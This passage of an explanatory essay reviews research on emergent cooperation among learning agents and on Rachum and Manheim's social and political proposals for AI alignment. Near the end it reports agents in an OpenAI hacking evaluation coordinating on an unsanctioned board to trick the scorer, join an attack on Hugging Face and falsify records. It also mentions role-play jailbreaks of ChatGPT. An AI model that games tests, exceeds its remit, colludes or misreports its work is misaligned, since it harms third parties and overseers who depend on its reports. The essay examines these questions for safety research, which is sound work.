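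*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* criticises LOLA for looking only a few steps ahead, assuming that the opponent is an ordinary learner, and needing access to the opponent's learning algorithm. It introduces M-FOS, which treats each episode as one move in a larger game and learns which moves bring high reward over many episodes. AdAlign is a simpler method in which an agent makes mutually beneficial actions more probable when its interaction with the other agent has gone well. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque (2025) proved that earlier opponent-shaping methods implicitly do the same.

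In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, Rachum wrote that he was most excited about the LOLA family, and M-FOS in particular, as a way to elicit reciprocity and team formation. By May 2024 he had switched from M-FOS to POLA, another method in the family, because he thought the larger game was a complex solution to a problem he didn't have. The Cooperative AI Foundation had just rejected his proposal to use opponent shaping for interpretability and corrigibility. Its reviewers thought he was applying multi-agent methods to aligning a single system, which was outside the foundation's focus.

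That October, Rachum announced his own opponent-shaping algorithm, Viola, but saved the details for a future paper. He ran it on three agents, each playing the Prisoner's Dilemma separately against each of the others. Two of them responded to each other for most of the run, notably between epochs 80 and 200 (an epoch is one step of training). But between epochs 30 and 65, one kept cooperating while the other defected, and Rachum did not know why.

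In January 2025 Rachum described a game in which six agents met anonymous partners for 50 rounds at a time. He wrote that most or all of them would usually learn to reciprocate, thanks to opponent shaping. He then cancelled the reward for cooperation between odd-numbered and even-numbered agents, and two teams formed. He called this a warm-up exercise, since the rules had more or less forced the result.

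These informal reports include no comparison with other methods, and later ones are less encouraging. In mid-2025 Rachum was investigating why his agents' cooperation rates kept oscillating, and by October he was moving from social behaviour to explainability. He had developed a method called Experience Breakdown to find out why his agents failed to reciprocate, but in March 2026 he reported that its output had almost never explained anything in a driving simulation. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), the paper that came out of the project, defines a behaviour as any function that turns a policy into a number, and proposes ways to adapt existing methods to explain such numbers.

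Rachum appears to have published no result in which reciprocity emerges. The list of papers on his home page in May 2026 included none on the subject.

### Reciprocity without shared rewards

Other researchers have since obtained cooperation with less help than Baker gave his agents. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents at Google on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without changing the rewards. Each agent played another learner in half its episodes and one of a wide variety of fixed strategies in the rest. It wasn't told which it was facing and had to infer this from up to 100 rounds of play.

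These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner, or if Weis and colleagues told them who their opponent was.

The researchers traced the cause in stages. An agent that trained against many fixed strategies learned to adapt to its opponent during a game. This made it vulnerable to extortion, in which an opponent steers it into cooperating on unfair terms. A new agent then learned to extort it. When two such extortionists trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This also explains why knowing the opponent's identity was harmful. An agent that knows who it is playing doesn't need to watch its opponent's behaviour, so the opponent can't influence it.

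The study covers only pairs. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) tested indirect reciprocity in a population of 500 learning agents. Agents played single games with random partners and saw both players' reputations, which were either good or bad. Under a norm called Stern Judging, an agent earned a good reputation by cooperating with a partner who had a good reputation or defecting against one who had a bad reputation. The population learned to cooperate under this norm and under a more lenient one, where agents earned a bad reputation only by defecting against a partner with a good reputation.

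Under the three other norms that Chiva Gil plotted, everyone ended up defecting. One of these gave a good reputation to any agent that cooperated, whoever its partner was. It probably failed because an agent that punished a defector damaged its own reputation. This is close to the group behaviour that Rachum asked about in 2021, except that a central program applied the norm and the agents did not have to invent it.

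### A proposal to give agents pain

In 2025, in the last of their three LessWrong posts, Rachum and Manheim proposed another way to make agents care how they treat one another. They observed that pain makes people and animals perform worse; someone with a toothache, for example, finds it harder to concentrate and to be pleasant. They would imitate this by adding random noise to an agent's neural network whenever its reward fell below a threshold. The noise would be stronger the lower the reward, and might fade gradually after the reward recovered. The noise would cause the agent to make more mistakes, which could lower its reward further and prolong the noise.

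Its partners would train alongside it, perhaps with AdAlign, and learn to predict the effects. If two agents needed each other for a task, one agent's pain would also hinder the other, so each might learn not to hurt its partner and even to move harmful objects out of its way. If they competed, one might learn to cause the other pain, and the victim might learn to retaliate until the attacks stopped.

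Rachum and Manheim have not tested the idea and describe it as a wild guess. A calculation with the rewards from Rachum's slides shows one way it could backfire. Against a partner that steadily retaliates, an agent that keeps defecting gets −1 a round. If the partner is in so much pain that it chooses at random, the defector gets 2 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.5. Mutual cooperation would still give the agent more, at 1 point a round, but defecting would leave it only half a point worse off instead of 2 points. Pain may therefore protect an agent whose partner depends on its competence, but it may also make retaliation less effective.

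One commenter asked why evolution had not removed pain if it generally made animals perform worse, and suggested that it must have some benefit, such as better self-protection. Rachum agreed that pain probably began this way, but said that social structures had since evolved around it. He called worse performance "a bug on the individual level but a feature on the social level", and added that it would be hard to be friends with someone who had no insecurities.

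The reply suggests why human groups might depend on their members' weaknesses, but the objection also applies to training agents. Noise lowers an agent's reward, so learning would favour networks that noise disturbs less, even if the noise helped the group. The designers could keep increasing the noise to compensate. To find out whether pain changes how agents treat each other, they could compare agents whose noise follows low reward with agents that receive the same amount of noise at random times. If the proposal is right, partners that share a task should become more careful only when noise follows low reward, because their own behaviour can then cause it.

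## The argument that agents' social life matters for alignment

The pain proposal is part of a wider argument that Rachum has been developing since August 2024, when the Future of Life Institute published *Can AI agents learn to be good?* He starts from a thought experiment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a robot learns by trial and error to fetch coffee and its reward depends on quality, price and speed. In Rachum's version, the robot may discover that it can lower the price by using a stolen credit card, save two minutes by jumping the queue, and save even more time by killing the other customers, although nobody designed it to do harm. Forbidding such acts one at a time is difficult because ethical rules are hard to define and people find ways round them, as when they got ChatGPT to break its rules by asking it to play a role.

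Rachum would like agents to understand what is good without depending on rules. His case has four premises:

1. Any fixed set of moral rules breaks down in some hard case.
2. People learn what is good through experience with other people.
3. Artificial agents could go through a similar process among themselves.
4. They could apply what they learned to real tasks in a way that fits human values.

### Where rules break down

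Rachum's hard case is the trolley problem, in which a self-driving car must either swerve and kill one person or stay on course and kill five. He suggests that morality may have its own version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a machine could check, leaves some statements about arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. In the moral version, every system of rules would face at least one dilemma that nobody could resolve without breaking a rule or inventing a new one.

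The analogy is loose. In a dilemma, two rules require incompatible actions, which is closer to inconsistency than to incompleteness. Ranking the rules also avoids dilemmas. For example, "minimise deaths, and if there is a tie, don't swerve" always gives an answer. Many people would hate some of its answers, and this seems to be Rachum's real concern. But they would also hate some of the choices made by an agent without rules. Rachum and Manheim wrote a year later that people will be angry with the car whichever choice it makes.

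The ChatGPT example involves a different failure, because a ban on giving instructions for making illegal drugs poses no dilemma. The model failed to recognise when the ban applied. A conscience learned in society could fail in the same way, since con artists fool decent people. Rules are also not the only existing method. Rachum himself describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the responses that people prefer. If rules are inadequate, agents could learn from people's judgements instead of from one another.

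### What agents could learn from one another

The claim that people learn morality socially is the least controversial of the four. *Not just for therapy chatbots*, an essay on compassion in AI, cites compelling evidence that sharing others' feelings matters for moral development, while accepting that such feelings can interfere with impartial judgement. But people pick up their group's prejudices in much the same way. Children also start with evolved dispositions, whereas Rachum's agents started with untrained networks.

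To suggest that agents could go through something similar, Rachum points to *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, a 2023 position paper speculating that agents in social relationships will solve problems that a single agent can't. He also mentions Concordia, a Google DeepMind project in which language models talk to each other, and his own dominance hierarchies. This work is good evidence that agents acquire social habits that nobody programmed, but not that they acquire morals. The lowest agent in Chicken Coop loses points game after game for no reason anyone would call fair. Rachum acknowledges that it is unclear how to get learning algorithms to give weight to their teammates' rewards.

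The last premise is the weakest. An agent that learns fairness from its peers learns to be fair to those who can repay or punish it, and people may be unable to do either to a much more capable AI. Rachum and Manheim raise this problem themselves when they compare "would future AI care about humans?" with "do humans care about ants?" Human morality developed among humans, and most people still give little thought to ants.

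"This line of research is not being applied to AI Safety yet," Rachum wrote in 2024. Agents would first have to show social behaviour much closer to the human level, including an understanding of right and wrong. Researchers would then have to train them on real tasks and get them to apply that understanding in ways compatible with human values, norms and cultures.

### Whether groups are easier to understand and correct

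In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, Rachum also says he believes that a group of agents working on a task can provide interpretability and corrigibility, just as a human team works more transparently than one person does. This is a separate claim, and it doesn't require agents to become good. It has some appeal, because a lone worker can keep a plan in her head, while colleagues have to divide up the work, explain themselves and object to each other. A manager can also read their messages or replace one of them.

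OpenAI unintentionally produced some evidence on this in July 2026, when it ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation, on a test of hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

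Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. They soon developed norms for claiming, pausing and vetoing work, and one agent became a coordinator, sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Rachum had been trying to get agents to form teams and look beyond their own rewards, and these agents did both to cheat.

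The group also reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone, so social dynamics clearly matter for safety. The case for transparency is much weaker. Afterwards, the investigators could read more than 70,000 messages and files and work out who had organised what. But OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale.

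This did not directly test Rachum's claim, which concerns agents that designers put together as a team. A fairer test would give the same task to a single agent and to a team of equal ability, then compare how often human overseers notice misconduct and how readily the agents stop when told to.

### Conflict as something worth keeping

Rachum and Manheim approached alignment from political philosophy in their three-part 2025 series. Manheim's forum account, Davidmanheim, lists the parts as *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment* (21 August), *Messy on Purpose* (7 October) and *12 Angry Agents* (14 October).

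Rachum and Manheim use "conservative" to mean inclined to keep social rules until someone shows that they do harm, and "liberal" to mean inclined to drop rules until someone justifies them. They consider most alignment proposals liberal. They argue that an AI that optimised for people's satisfaction would remove limits, because limits hurt, and that everyone would then live in a world that adapted to them and never required a compromise. They would prefer a machine that disagrees in human ways, for example through argument, ritual and deference. They compare AI to a child, whose parents do not succeed by producing a copy of themselves.

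They draw on *agonistic democracy*, a school of political thought that holds that institutions should contain conflict rather than remove it. Their main target is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. They object that CEV treats disagreement as something better thinking would end.

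*Messy on Purpose* argues that there is no single answer to what an AI should maximise. It cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. It concludes that society must choose between lasting conflict and erasing the losers' views. This conclusion goes too far, because the theorem concerns only rankings. A method that could also compare how strongly people care about each option might avoid the theorem's result.

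They propose giving AI systems responsibilities instead of goals. A system with the goal of making people happy always has a reason to do more, whereas one with a responsibility not to obstruct anyone's pursuit of happiness has done enough once it stays out of the way. Each AI system would have to follow existing norms and make sure the effects of its actions were broadly acceptable. People would hand over authority slowly, with veto points and expiry dates, and only where they could take it back.

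Rachum and Manheim also suggest that AI systems should at most be *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts from a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q*. This limits the damage if the score is wrong. If actions picked at random from the whole set do average harm *h*, the quantilizer's average harm can't exceed *h*/*q*. A quantilizer that draws from the best tenth therefore does at most ten times the ordinary harm on average, whereas a maximiser, which always chooses the highest-scoring action, has no such limit.

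However, responsibilities are very close to rules, and Rachum's 2024 argument began with the failure of rules in hard cases. The posts' answer is that a responsible system should avoid cases where norms conflict, as considerate members of an online forum avoid inflammatory topics. But a car whose brakes have failed can't avoid such a case. Someone must also decide what counts as "broadly acceptable", which reopens the disagreements that the proposal was supposed to leave unresolved.

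The second post names Rachum's dominance research as one possible foundation. If researchers understood how power relations form among agents, they might be able to shape those between AI systems and people. Rachum and Manheim say the research is still several steps from a solution.

### A jury of agents

The third post uses the film *12 Angry Men* (1957) to explain how conflict among agents could produce moral judgement. Twelve jurors must decide whether a teenager murdered his father. Eleven vote guilty at first, and the one dissenter, juror 8, gradually persuades the others. The evidence includes a threat the boy shouted, that he would kill his father. Juror 3 loses his temper and shouts the same threat at juror 8, plainly without meaning it, and the others see that the boy may not have meant it either.

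Rachum and Manheim call this *resonance*, as when a plucked guitar string makes another string tuned to the same frequency vibrate. In the film, the boy's quarrel with his father has the same structure as juror 3's quarrel with juror 8. Rachum and Manheim suggest that it also sets off a third quarrel inside each juror, between the part that explodes with anger and the part that has been the target of anger. On this account, empathy is the spread of one pattern of conflict from pair to pair. They hope that agents that can hurt one another would also develop empathy, and that a group of such agents could then make just decisions.

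On a plainer reading of the scene, Juror 3 provides a counterexample to the inference that anyone who makes such a threat means it, and a juror could take that point without feeling anything. Even if resonance is real, it need not lead to kindness. A commenter on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* observed that glimpsing another person's happiness can feed envy, and glimpsing their misery, schadenfreude.

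Juries may also work for reasons that have little to do with conflict. If eleven jurors judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time. Quarrels and peer pressure, which the post says help change votes in the film, make the jurors less independent. Copies of one AI model may not be independent even without such pressure, and if eleven copies always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

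The film's dissenter has power because the verdict must be unanimous, but OpenAI's agents had no such rule. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity against Hugging Face to be malicious and refused to take part, but the attack went ahead without it. A similar group with a unanimity rule might have behaved differently, though that would be due more to the rule than to the argument.

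Rachum and Manheim think reinforcement learning agents are more "juror-like" than language models. They write that an RL agent prefers good outcomes to bad ones, while a language model that wins at chess is only predicting the next word and has no preference for winning over forfeiting. In a footnote they add that developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, but that a deployed model does not compute or maximise a reward.

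The footnote undermines the contrast, because Rachum's own agents don't compute a reward after training either. Their networks turn an observation into action probabilities, and whatever preference they have is a habit left by training. Reinforcement learning now leaves such habits in language models as well. OpenAI's agents were language models, and many of them spent days looking for ways to pass tests that they could not pass honestly. The remaining difference is the starting point. Only language models are trained on human writing, including an enormous amount about right and wrong, before their first reward.

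### Objections from readers

The first post got many more comments than the others. Manheim appears to have written the main replies. Their writer mentions his own Substack on cooperation and the lack of meaningful oversight of AI, and posts on both subjects appear under the name Davidmanheim.

One reader argued that people tolerate disagreement because they depend on each other, and that advanced AI would end this dependence. Hardly anyone can thrive outside society, and no individual can overpower everyone else, so even bitter opponents have reason to compromise. In Chicken Coop, for example, an agent facing a determined hawk loses 10 points by fighting and 2 by yielding, so it yields. A much stronger agent that lost only 1 point in a fight would do better to fight whatever its opponent did. This is a serious problem for any plan to base safety on social dynamics. *Messy on Purpose* partly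 concedes it, since Rachum and Manheim expect that people who build smarter-than-human AI will eventually lose control of it.

Another reader thought that competition would erode the norms even if everyone wanted to keep them, because communities that refused to adapt would lose resources to those that did. The reader saw only three ways out: advanced AI doesn't arrive soon, it arrives slowly under careful regulation, or a single power enforces the norms on everyone, which conservatives would be unlikely to welcome. Manheim agreed that the current course preserves no values, conservative or otherwise. When the reader complained that he still hadn't addressed whether the approach was viable, Manheim replied that he had never argued in the post that it was possible.

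A third objection was that CEV doesn't depend on values converging. The proposal includes a prediction that many disagreements would fade if people understood more, but it also covers the case where that prediction is wrong. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed only in part, the AI would help with that part, and if they didn't agree at all, the procedure would return an error. The same reader asked whether the case for conflict also counted against markets, mediation and democracy. Manheim accepted that CEV could work as described, but said that people who rely on it usually expect disagreements to dissolve. He said he didn't think conflict was good in itself, but worried about solutions that settle people's conflicts without involving them.

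This narrower position is easier to defend, but it is hard to reconcile with the third post. A jury of AI agents that reached verdicts on people's behalf would also settle people's conflicts without them, no matter how much the agents had suffered over the decision.

The last objection appears to come from Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks. He argued that developers will build AI that follows their instructions because this serves their interests and lets them correct mistakes. An AI that acts on its own values, he argued, has to have the right ones from the start. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that systems that safely follow instructions can tolerate more error in their motivations than systems that pursue long-term goals as hard as they can.

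Manheim replied that following instructions guarantees neither good results nor corrigibility. He also doubted that developers can still separate the technical problem from the choice of values, since current methods train values into language models. Herd agreed that instruction-following was a worrying target but expected developers to choose it anyway. The Hugging Face attack gives both men some support. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Better instruction-following would have helped, but developers evidently can't rely on it yet.

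### Managing disagreement through norms

Joel Leibo and Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind, who commented on a draft of the first post, had worked on a similar argument. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, also treat deep disagreement as permanent and reject the idea that ideal reasoning would bring everyone to the same values. They classify CEV as a "mistake theory", one that treats disagreements as errors. They replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?"

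They value conflict less than Rachum and Manheim do. They want to preserve the institutions and practices that keep it peaceful, such as courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. These work even when people follow them out of self-interest or inertia, so AI systems would need to behave appropriately in each setting but would not need empathy or a conscience. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from a comedy-writing assistant and unacceptable from a technical support one. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms, and would reward or penalise those systems as they do people.

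Leibo and colleagues also address the problem of dependence more directly. They expect some agents, human or artificial, to seek power, and they would spread authority across many overlapping institutions so that no agent or coalition could overwhelm the rest. That would keep even strong AI systems dependent on others, if the institutions were in place first and the systems did not combine against them. AI systems can combine quickly, as about 700 of OpenAI's agents did within days on a message board they had built themselves.
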